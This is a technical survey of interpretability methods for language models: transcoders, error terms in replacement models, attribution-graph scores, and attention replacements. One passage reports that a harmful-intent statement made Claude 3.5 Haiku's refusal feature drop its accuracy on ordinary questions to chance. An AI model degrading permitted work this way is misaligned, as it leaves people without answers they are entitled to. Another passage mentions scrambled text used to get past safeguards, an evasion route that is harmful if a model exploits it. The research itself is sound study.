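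For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues used the method to confirm that "correct answer" features in the keys draw attention to option B. They then reduced these features on B and added them to A or C, which changed the model's answer. They could not fully trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

It also matters which heads carry an edge. When the model judges whether a banana is a stated colour, such as yellow, information from "banana" reaches the answer through one group of heads if the colour is right and through another if it is wrong. Summing an edge over all heads hides this difference, which determines whether the model answers "Yes" or "No".

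Splitting an edge into contributions from individual heads is difficult when the features are several layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, influence can pass through any head or skip attention at each layer. Over five layers this gives $13^5$, or 371,293, routes, before counting the token positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so no edge passes through more than one layer of attention.

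They tried three kinds of dictionary for this. Two of them, attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders, approximate what attention adds to the residual stream. With both, errors accumulated over the layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Residual-stream SAEs avoid this because they reconstruct the whole stream separately at each layer of the original run. But the MLPs remain in the path, so influence through them is no longer linear, and the measured influence may hold only for inputs close to the prompt being studied.

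The expanded score does not fully explain the pattern either, because the attention a position gets also depends on the scores of other positions. A position with a score of 5 gets 99% of the attention if the only other position scores 0, but 27% if the other scores 6. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the contributions to the other position's score, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

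Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies the method to a case where the competition changes the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option test, but when a statement of harmful intent came first, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

The model still seemed to represent the right answers, since its "correct answer" feature remained more active on the right option in 93% of cases. But the heads that normally select that option no longer reliably attended to it. The researchers traced the change to a harm-detecting feature in the keys and a feature in the query that is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative. In a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction between these two features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, even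 when the researchers suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

That result is strong evidence that the refusal feature matters, but the role of the keys is less fully explained. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The refusal feature also interacted with the SAE-like dictionary's reconstruction error in ways the researchers had not worked out. A frozen pattern would have recorded the heads' changed attention without showing any of these causes.

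These analyses run the original model and use dictionaries only to describe its activations, so they do not reintroduce compounding error. Reconstruction errors still leave part of each attention score unexplained. If features supplied 80% of the relevant signal in both the query and the key, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score.

### Tracing attention without replacing anything

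*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains attention without dictionaries. Its method, ACC++, expresses the residual stream as the exact sum of the token embedding and the outputs of earlier attention heads and MLPs. It splits a head's $W_{QK}$ matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Each candidate cause of the head's attention is the contribution of one term in the sum along one of these directions.

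ACC++ removes the candidates in order of their estimated effect on the attention weight, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation for that weight. ACC++ then repeats this process for the earlier heads it has found. Because it measures the weight rather than the score, it accounts for competition between positions.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On Gemma 2 2B, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the previous version of the method. A language model could describe the meaning of 63% of the edges in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B well enough to pass a statistical test. The test is lenient, since it only requires a description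 to fit the strongest examples better than random ones.

ACC++ has no reconstruction error to compound, because every part it uses comes from the original model. It explains the attention that frozen graphs leave out, but it treats each MLP as a single node, so it does not explain the MLP computations that transcoders are meant to make readable. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a related approach, dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts.

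### Sparse replacements for attention

A more ambitious option is to replace attention too, with components that compute their own interpretable patterns. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an original attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers ran into training difficulties they could not resolve.

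Their multi-token transcoders were easier to train. Each feature reads from earlier positions using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Limiting each feature to a single head typically required two to four times as many active features for the same error, which suggests that heads share much of their computation. Because these transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, they can't explain how the model forms them. SAEs on attention outputs don't explain this either.

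*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition (2025)* introduces a replacement that computes its own patterns, called Lorsa. It has far more heads than the original layer but allows only a few to be active on each token. Each head moves a single number, so its output is

$$z_t\, w_O, \qquad z_t = \sum_{s} A_{t,s}\,(w_V \cdot x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the attention layer's input at position $s$, $w_V$ is the direction the head reads and $w_O$ is the direction it writes. A Lorsa head is therefore much like a transcoder feature that can read from other positions. Many of the parameters in early versions did nothing. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs (2025)* reports that starting the heads in the directions the original attention uses sharply reduces this waste and improves reconstruction.

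In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Lorsa to replace the attention layers and transcoders to replace the MLPs of a 15-layer chess model. The model's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each replacement has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active per square.

For every part, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times the average length of the original output, and the explained variance was above 60%. Lorsa explained less of the variance in the middle layers. The unexplained share of the variance can be much larger than 9% (0.3 squared) if much of the output is the same on every square, because that constant part adds to the output's length but not to its variance.

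In one chess position, White can checkmate by moving the queen to h7, where a bishop on d3 protects it. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this transfer in all three lowered the model's probability for the winning move from 28.75% to 23.35%. The features therefore explain part of how attention contributes to the move, which would remain unexplained if the attention pattern were frozen.

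The error figures describe each part separately, and Lin and colleagues report no run with all 30 replacements in place. They trace circuits by changing one feature at a time in the original model and letting the later layers respond. Compounding error doesn't affect that procedure, but the results don't show whether the model could still play chess using all the replacements at once.

If they ran together, compounding error would return, and it would have more sources than in a model with only its MLPs replaced. Each Lorsa layer adds its own reconstruction error and computes its attention patterns from a residual stream that earlier replacements have distorted. Freezing those patterns would prevent errors from changing them, but it would also remove the explanation Lorsa is meant to provide. The same applies to the "Complete Replacement Models" in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable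 Attention*, which combine Lorsa and transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, and to the full replacement of GPT-2 described earlier.

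## Error terms that make the replacement exact on one prompt

Freezing attention and normalization limits how errors spread, but the transcoders still introduce them. On a single prompt, researchers can cancel these errors by measuring what each transcoder misses and adding it back. This produces the local replacement model mentioned earlier, which Ameisen and colleagues use to build their attribution graphs.

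### The algorithm

For layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, the error term is

$$\varepsilon_{\ell,c} = y_{\ell,c} - \hat y_{\ell,c},$$

where $y_{\ell,c}$ is the original MLP's output and $\hat y_{\ell,c}$ is what the transcoder produces from the original model's activations. Building the corrected model takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the input and output of every MLP, along with the attention patterns and normalization denominators.
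2. Give each transcoder its recorded input, as in the clean-input test.
3. Subtract each transcoder's output from the recorded MLP output and store the difference.
4. Run the replacement model on the same prompt with attention patterns and denominators frozen, adding the stored error term to the transcoder's output at each layer and position.

The original MLPs run only in the first step. From then on, every error term is a constant vector with as many entries as the residual stream.

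Error terms hold a lot of information. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, which has 17 MLPs, a 20-token prompt needs 340 error terms. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen 3 8B has 360 active features per token, while the error terms for each token are 36 vectors of 4,096 entries, or about 147,000 numbers.

### Why the correction is exact

Let $\tilde h_{\ell,c}$ be the stream entering layer $\ell$ in the corrected model and $h_{\ell,c}$ the stream in the original. We prove by induction on $\ell$ that the two are equal at every layer and position.

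They are equal before the first layer, because both models start from the same token vectors. Now suppose they are equal at every position up to and including the input to layer $\ell$. Attention uses the same patterns on the same stream, so it adds the same vector in both models, and the transcoder receives the original MLP input $x_{\ell,c}$. Its output is therefore $\hat y_{\ell,c}$, the same as in step 2. Adding the error term gives

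$$\tilde h_{\ell+1,c} = x_{\ell,c} + \hat y_{\ell,c} + \varepsilon_{\ell,c} = x_{\ell,c} + y_{\ell,c} = h_{\ell+1,c}.$$

The streams are then equal at the next layer too, and so on up to the logits. The same holds for cross-layer transcoders, whose output at layer $\ell$ depends on features from every earlier layer, because those features have also received their original inputs. In practice the two models differ only by rounding error.

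The proof does not depend on the transcoders being accurate. If a transcoder always returned zero, its error term would be the MLP's entire output and the corrected model would still be exact.

### A two-layer example

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 2. The first MLP adds 3, while its transcoder adds only 2.7. The second MLP adds 0.6 times its input. Its transcoder has one feature and adds

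$$10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{input} - 4.8).$$

In the original model, the stream rises to 5, the second MLP adds 3, and the stream ends at 8. On the clean input of 5, the second transcoder adds 2, so it misses a third of the MLP's output.

Without correction, the first transcoder leaves the stream at 4.7. This is below the second feature's threshold of 4.8, so the feature switches off and the stream ends at 4.7. The final error is 3.3, although the two transcoders have errors of only 0.3 and 1.0 on clean inputs. The error recursion splits the 3.3 into 0.48 of propagated error, 1.0 of new error and 1.82 of extra error.

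The error terms are 0.3 and 1.0. Adding 0.3 at the first layer brings the stream back to 5 and switches the second feature on again. That feature adds 2, the second error term adds 1, and the stream ends at 8.

Now lower the stream by 0.3 between the layers, in both the original and the corrected model.

| Model | Stream after layer 1 | Added at layer 2 | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
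| Transcoders alone | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Transcoders with error terms | 5.0 | 2.0 + 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Original, stream lowered by 0.3 | 4.7 | 2.82 | 7.52 |
| Transcoders with error terms, stream lowered by 0.3 | 4.7 | 0 + 1.0 | 5.7 |

The original model's output falls by 0.48 and the corrected model's by 2.3, almost five times as much. The error terms correct the output at one point, but because they are constants, they don't change the transcoder's slope there. Near an input of 5, the MLP's output changes by 0.6 for each unit of change in its input, while the transcoder's changes by 10.

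For the same reason, error terms from one prompt do not make the replacement exact on another. If the stream started at 2.1, the original model would end at 8.16, but the corrected model with the old error terms would end at 9.1. Goodfire ran its local replacement model for GPT2-small on about 100 prompts that differed only in a year, and each prompt needs its own error terms.

### Error terms in *Sparse Feature Circuits*

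This use of error terms predates transcoder graphs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied it with SAEs to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer. These SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. They rewrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, which changes none of the model's values but lets both features and error terms be nodes in a circuit.

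Their main test was verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each node affects the choice of verb and kept the nodes with the largest effects. To check the resulting circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

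Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. It is $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ when only the circuit keeps its values, and $m(\varnothing)$ when every node is set to its average. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favors the circuits because an error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, so they repeated the test without error terms. As noted earlier, removing the error terms for the residual stream did more damage than removing those for the attention and MLP outputs. It also limited how well any circuit could do. Anthropic's error terms are for MLP outputs, where removal did less damage in this study, but its replacement model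 still does poorly without them.

Marks and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing parts of the circuit and keeping everything else. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error term left in place. The error terms could not produce the behaviour on their own, which is some evidence that the features contributed to it. This result concerns grammar in a very small model, though, and error terms could matter more where a dictionary covers the subject less well.

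Circuits small enough to read were much less complete. Marks and colleagues labelled by hand the nodes of an 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in the sentence about the athlete, and the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

### Why no edges lead into an error node

In an attribution graph, each error term becomes an error node. Researchers calculate its edges to later features and to the output in the same linear way as a feature's edges. But an error node has no incoming edges, and Ameisen and colleagues write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere".

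The lack of incoming edges follows from treating the error term as a constant. An edge from an earlier feature to an error node would have to describe how the error changes when that feature changes. In the two-layer example, the second transcoder's error on an input $x$ is

$$0.6x - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4.8).$$

If the error term followed this formula, the corrected model would match the original when the stream drops to 4.7. The feature would add nothing, the error term would rise from 1.0 to 2.82, and the stream would end at 7.52. However, the transcoder and error term together would then be the original MLP. In a real model, tracing influence into the error term would mean tracing it through the MLP's neurons, which the transcoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

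Marks and colleagues do allow edges into error nodes. Their error is a function of the original activation, so they can estimate how earlier nodes change it. Even they have to hold it constant when they calculate the effect of a feature. If $\hat a$ is the reconstruction of an activation $a$, a program that recalculated the error after every change to a feature would compute

$$\hat a + (a - \hat a) = a ,$$

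and no feature would appear to have any effect. They solve this by fixing the error while they measure a feature's effect, and by letting influence from earlier layers bypass the dictionary.

Error terms are also hard to interpret from their content. A feature always writes in the same directions, so a researcher can collect texts that activate it and look for what they have in common. An error term can point in a different direction on every token, so the researcher has no comparable set of texts to examine.

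### Summing influence over paths

Because error nodes appear in the graph, researchers can measure how much of the output depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide the weights entering each node by their total so that they sum to 1. If a feature receives edges with weights 3, −1 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The shares form a matrix $A$, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. $A$ contains the paths with one edge, $A^2$ sums the paths with two edges, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other node is

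$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum has a finite number of terms because edges only lead forward through the model. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, their rows of $B$ are averaged in proportion to the tokens' probabilities.

Two scores come from these quantities, and Zhuo and colleagues define both precisely. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that runs from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node. Nothing leads into an error node, so every path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node, and the score is the share of influence that ends at input tokens.

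The completeness score is based on the share of each node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. It averages these shares over all nodes, giving more weight to those with more influence on the output. Because the score counts only direct input, a feature that gets 90% of its input from other features counts as 90% explained, even if those features depend heavily on error nodes further back.

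Both scores are easy to compute for the two-layer example if the first transcoder also has a single feature that depends only on the input token. The table shows where each node's input comes from.

| Receiving node | Input token | Layer-1 feature | Layer-1 error | Layer-2 feature | Layer-2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-1 feature | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| Layer-2 feature | 40% | 54% | 6% | – | – |
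| Output | 25% | 33.75% | 3.75% | 25% | 12.5% |

The token influences the output directly, through each feature alone and through both features in turn. The replacement score is

$$0.25 + 0.3375 + 0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.54 \approx 0.82 .$$

Completeness is the weighted average of the share of input that each node gets from nodes other than error nodes. That share is 83.75% for the output, 94% for the layer-2 feature and 100% for the layer-1 feature. With weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.4725, completeness is about 0.90.

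### Published scores

The replacement and completeness scores given earlier (0.61 and 0.80 for Anthropic's CLT, 0.37 and 0.78 for its per-layer transcoders) come from two graphs of one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues offer these scores as an illustration and report averages over 260 prompts only in a chart. In that chart, too, the largest improvement came from switching to a CLT, and adding more features gave large but diminishing gains.

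Other groups have since reported scores for CLTs on open models. Zhuo and colleagues' scores are for the version that selects features jointly across layers. *CLT-Forge* gives approximate scores for two models. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, gives scores for five short prompts on Gemma 2 2B, and the table shows the averages across prompts.

| Model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
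|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A higher replacement score doesn't necessarily mean a better dictionary. The CLTs in *CLT-Forge* leave 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.5% for Anthropic's largest CLT on the 18-layer model, yet their replacement score is higher than Anthropic's 0.61. These scores come from different models and prompts, and the prompt alone can change the score. On Gemma 2 2B, the same dictionary scored 0.73 on a question about the opposite of "small" and 0.63 on one about the diaphragm.

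Replacement scores can also rise because more features are active. Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the JumpReLU version had the highest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. The version with the highest replacement score had 360 active features per token.

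Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. Including every neuron leaves nothing out, so the replacement score is 1.0, but in that case the score is meaningless as a test of understanding. They therefore compare methods at equal $L_0$. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope's transcoders scored higher than the most active neurons, but the TopK transcoders they tested did not.

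Taking absolute values can also hide the importance of an error term. Suppose a node receives +5 and −4 from two features and +1 from an error node. The error node's share is only 10% when measured by absolute values, but the signed sum is 2, and half of it comes from the error.

### Pruned graphs explain less

Researchers read much smaller graphs than they compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces at most the 7,500 most influential features on a prompt, then keeps the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues use the same threshold, which removes about 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges.

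To score a pruned graph, they count everything they have removed as error. For one prompt, about the acronym of an invented organization, the results were:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The post on Gemma 2 2B applies the same rule, counting as error every feature that its software has not sorted into a labelled group. This lowers the average replacement score from 0.70 to 0.54, and completeness from 0.90 to 0.83. Part of the gap between a readable graph and the model thus comes from keeping the graph short, and a better dictionary would not necessarily remove that part.

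### A request hidden in scrambled text

In some graphs, error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an office macro that finds and steals passwords, but scrambled the spelling and capitalization of most of the request. Haiku refused, and the local replacement model reproduces the refusal because its error terms make it exact on this prompt. Its graph contains features related to refusal on the tokens just before the answer.

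The graph doesn't show what activated those features, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and every path back from the refusal stops there. Haiku may have recognized individual words, such as "passwords", or it may have responded to the scrambling itself as a sign of bad intent.

The authors don't find this surprising, because the prompt is unlike the text the CLT was trained on. *circuit-tracer* gives a general warning that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence starts at error nodes. This is a practical problem for safety research, where the important prompts are often unusual. People who try to get around a model's safeguards deliberately write text that the model has rarely seen, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to reconstruct the model's activations on it poorly.

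### Whether error terms conceal failure

One could argue that error terms hide what a replacement model should reveal, because they come from running the original model on the same prompt and can contain part of the answer. Suppose a late MLP produces "Denmark" and the dictionary has no feature for it. The error term supplies "Denmark", so the corrected model still answers correctly. Anyone who looks only at the output would conclude that the dictionary had captured the computation. The 98.7% agreement reported for Qwen3-0.6B may be an example of this.

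The usual defence of error terms is that they make the failure visible. In the Denmark example, the graph would show a strong edge from an error node to the answer, and the scores would fall accordingly. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs seemed better, and suggested using this share to measure an SAE's quality.

Without the error terms, the graph would describe a computation that the original model did not perform. In the two-layer example, the second feature is active on the original input but inactive in an uncorrected run, so the graph would omit it. Goodfire reports 59% token accuracy for its CLT on GPT2-small, similar to Anthropic's 50%. With replacements of this quality, many uncorrected graphs would explain the wrong answer.

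The defence seems right but incomplete. The objection applies to treating exactness as evidence, and a researcher can avoid that by reporting how the model performs without error terms, as Ameisen and colleagues do. But the scores capture only part of the failure. In the two-layer example, the first error term has about 5% of the influence on the output, yet removing it switches off the second feature and lowers the output from 8 to 5.7, a fall of 29%. The score misses this because it measures the error's share of the feature's input, not whether the feature would stay active without the error.

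A transcoder that behaves like its MLP can also get the same scores as one that only gives the same output on this prompt. If the second transcoder in the example instead added $0.6x - 1$ on inputs near 5, it would still add 2 on the clean input, so its error term would still be 1.0 and both scores would stay the same. But when the stream dropped by 0.3, the final value would be 7.52, exactly as in the original model, rather than the 5.7 produced with the earlier transcoder.

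## How the corrected model responds when it is perturbed

Error terms make the corrected model agree with the original on one prompt, as long as nothing changes. But researchers usually want an attribution graph to predict the effects of changes too. If a graph connects a "Copenhagen" feature to "Denmark", they want to know whether weakening that feature would make "Denmark" less likely in the original model. Testing this requires changing the residual stream, but the error terms stay fixed at the values computed before the change.

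### What the error terms leave uncorrected

Suppose a researcher makes the same change to the stream in both models. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the resulting change in the MLP's input at layer $\ell$ of the original model, and $\tilde\Delta_\ell$ the change in the corrected model. With a per-layer transcoder, the corrected model's output at that layer changes by

$$\big[T_\ell(x_\ell+\tilde\Delta_\ell)+\varepsilon_\ell\big]-\big[T_\ell(x_\ell)+\varepsilon_\ell\big] = T_\ell(x_\ell+\tilde\Delta_\ell)-T_\ell(x_\ell).$$

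The error term cancels, so the response comes from the transcoder alone. Error terms cancel for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) too, although its output at a layer also depends on changes to features in earlier layers.

The original MLP's output changes by $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell+\Delta_\ell)-\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$. With $r_\ell$ again standing for the transcoder's error, the difference between the two responses is

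$$\underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell+\Delta_\ell)-\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell+\tilde\Delta_\ell)}_{\text{propagated}} + \underbrace{r_\ell(x_\ell+\tilde\Delta_\ell)-r_\ell(x_\ell)}_{\text{extra error}} .$$

In the error recursion, the error terms remove the new error but not the extra error. At the first MLP after the change, the original and corrected models receive the same input, so only extra error arises. Later layers pass this discrepancy on and their own transcoders add to it, so the error compounds again. This is why a small drop in the stream in the two-layer example lowered the corrected model's output almost five times as much as the original's.

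Ameisen and colleagues liken the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and diverges further away. The analogy slightly overstates how well the corrected model handles perturbations, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both a function's value and its slope at that point, while a constant error term only makes the value match.

### Anthropic's side-by-side test

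In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues measured this discrepancy on their 18-layer model. They applied the same perturbation to the original and corrected models at a single token position and ran both forward. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones to get its net change. They compared the two net changes by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and by normalized squared error, which also depends on size. They froze attention patterns in both models, but features that were inactive before the perturbation could become active in the corrected one.

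Ameisen and colleagues used three kinds of perturbation. The first adds a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, which is the direction the feature reads. The replacement model is most sensitive to these directions. The second adds a random direction, which may have little effect on either model. The third changes an upstream feature, which moves the stream in a direction the dictionary writes. They believe the third kind is closest to the changes that occur in normal use, and their most detailed results are for upstream features in layer 5.

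One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. For the largest dictionary, the cosine similarity at this distance ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 (angles of 53 to 37 degrees), depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation.

The two averages also suggest what kind of error this is. If the corrected model's change is $r$ times as long as the original's and their cosine is $c$, the normalized squared error is

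$$1 + r^2 - 2rc .$$

With a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least 0.36, and it is 0.40 if the two changes have equal length. So one layer later, most of the error seems to come from the two changes pointing in different directions. The formula applies only roughly to averages over many perturbations.

As a perturbation passes through more layers, the direction of the resulting change in the corrected model gradually matches the original model less well, and the size of the change can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the corrected model's frozen normalization denominators are responsible, since the original model recomputes these after a perturbation.

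Freezing the normalization denominators can change the size of a perturbation's effect without changing its direction. Suppose the unperturbed stream has length 10 at every layer, and a perturbation adds a component of length 10 at right angles to it. Each layer reads this component after normalization and adds 20% of what it reads in the same direction. With frozen denominators, the component grows by 20% per layer and reaches a length of 62 after ten layers. In the original model, the denominator grows with the perturbation, so each layer reads a weaker version and the component reaches only about 27. The cosine between the two changes is 1, but the change with frozen denominators is more than twice as long.

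Freezing the denominators in the original model as well would show how much of the discrepancy comes from freezing them. Freezing is unlikely to explain all of it, because the denominators are frozen at every dictionary size, but the size of the change was further off with larger dictionaries.

### Better reconstruction, worse response

Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but responded less accurately to perturbations, although the direction of the response was only slightly worse. Compared with CLTs, per-layer transcoders had similar cosines and a squared error that started lower but grew slightly faster in the largest models. Squared error depends on the strength of the perturbation, so for this comparison Ameisen and colleagues scaled each perturbation to change layer 6 by a fixed proportion of its size.

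Larger dictionaries also responded worse in tests on single layers, where errors can't compound. Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in the same 18-layer model to measure how closely their responses to tiny input changes match. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew, but was more stable for the mixtures of linear transforms the group also tested. A sparse transcoder can respond to only a limited number of directions, which helps explain why transcoders match MLPs poorly, but not why larger ones do worse at the same $L_0$.

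Larger dictionaries may have more features that are too specialized, because they have room for them. In Olah's absolute-value toy model, a feature for the repeated data point, whose first three inputs are 1, could add those inputs, subtract 2 and write the result to all three outputs. On the repeated point, this gives the correct output of 1 in each position. But if the first input rises by 0.1, all three outputs rise by 0.1, whereas in the original model only the first does. It is unknown whether such features cause the worse responses in real models.

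Olah proposes training transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. Comparing whole matrices would be very expensive, so the method compares the two responses to a random vector $v$ and penalizes

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_T\,v\rVert_2^2 .$$

In the toy model, the penalty removed the feature for the repeated point. However, a transcoder might reduce the penalty by using features that are barely active but have large weights, without learning the right mechanism. Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian includes weak responses unrelated to the active concept.

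Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Sparsity limits this score. If an MLP responded equally strongly to 400 directions and a transcoder copied 50 of them perfectly, the cosine would be $\sqrt{50/400}$, or 0.35. But features that closely match a neuron accounted for nearly all of the similarity, and the other features reached a cosine of only about 0.05 on their own. In late layers, the MLP's strongest neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, even without the trained correction they need to reconstruct the output well.

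They also found that, in two public CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The 0.3 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.8 because a Jacobian covers every input direction, while Anthropic's main test used only directions that features write.

### Constrained and iterative patching

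To check a particular graph, researchers usually change features in the original model. A CLT makes this harder because one feature writes to many layers. Adding or subtracting the feature's output at every layer as the model runs can count its effect twice.

Suppose the first MLP writes a signal of strength 1.0, and the next two each add 20% of the signal they read. They add 0.2 and 0.24, so the signal ends at 1.44. A CLT represents all three additions with one feature. If a researcher removes the first addition, the other two MLPs have nothing to amplify, so they add nothing. Subtracting the feature's later outputs then removes those additions a second time.

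| Intervention | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Final signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| Subtract the feature's output at every layer | 0 | −0.2 | −0.28 | −0.48 |
| Constrained patching over layers 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with constrained patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
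2. Choose an intervention layer, the last layer where the change will apply.
3. Change the feature's activation, and adjust the recorded MLP outputs up to the intervention layer by the resulting change in what the feature writes.
4. Clamp those MLPs to the adjusted outputs, so that they can't respond to one another's changes.
5. Let the original MLPs in later layers run as usual with attention patterns frozen, and measure the later features and the prediction.

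The choice of intervention layer affects the result. If the intervention layer is 5, changing a layer-1 feature can affect a layer-3 feature, but the clamped outputs of layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least some of the downstream effects of that change. If it is the last layer, every MLP output after the changed feature is fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't test how the model responds. If it is too early, the intervention omits some of what the feature writes. In the table's example, stopping at layer 1 would also give a final signal of 0, but only because the later MLPs depend on the first. If they got the signal from earlier information instead, their 0.44 would remain.

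In the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote the answer "DAG". As the intervention layer moves later, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off before layer 13, then shrink as more of the intermediate steps fall inside the clamped range.

Iterative patching includes effects within the range. After changing a feature, the researcher recomputes the features that read from the altered stream, uses their new outputs to update the stream again, and repeats this up to the intervention layer. The researcher then puts the resulting stream back into the original model. But the method uses the transcoders to calculate the effects within the range, and repeated encoding and decoding can lead to cascading errors, much as in the side-by-side test. Ameisen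 and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking the connections in a graph.

### Why graph influence still predicts ablations

Attribution graphs predict the results of ablations fairly well, even though the corrected model poorly predicts large effects many layers away. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph with constrained patching, from the feature's own layer $i$ to layer $i+2$. They measured how much each later feature's activation changed as a fraction of its original value, and compared this with the influence calculated from the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. In a similar test on 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted its effect on the final output better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did.

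This is compatible with the poor results of the side-by-side test because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of effects. If every real effect were a tenth of the predicted one, the correlation would still be 1. Ameisen and colleagues used absolute values, so the correlation doesn't reflect sign either. In addition, the influence scores are calculated from the unperturbed run, so the transcoders don't have to run again on perturbed input, where their errors would compound.

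Some of the agreement between prediction and measurement is also close to guaranteed. Suppose the graph gives feature A a contribution of 1.5 to feature B. To ablate A in the original model, a researcher subtracts what it writes from an MLP output. With attention frozen, the altered stream reaches B's encoder, and B's pre-activation falls by 1.5 unless an MLP or a normalization step in between changes the result. The prediction and the measurement both depend on the direction A writes and the direction B reads. Ameisen and colleagues point out that agreement is guaranteed if the intervention layer is the layer where B reads.

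The ablation is a real test of the next step, in which B activates a third feature, C. A graph that includes this step assumes that the original MLP at B's layer responds to the loss of A as the transcoder would. Only ablating A in the original model can show whether C then weakens.

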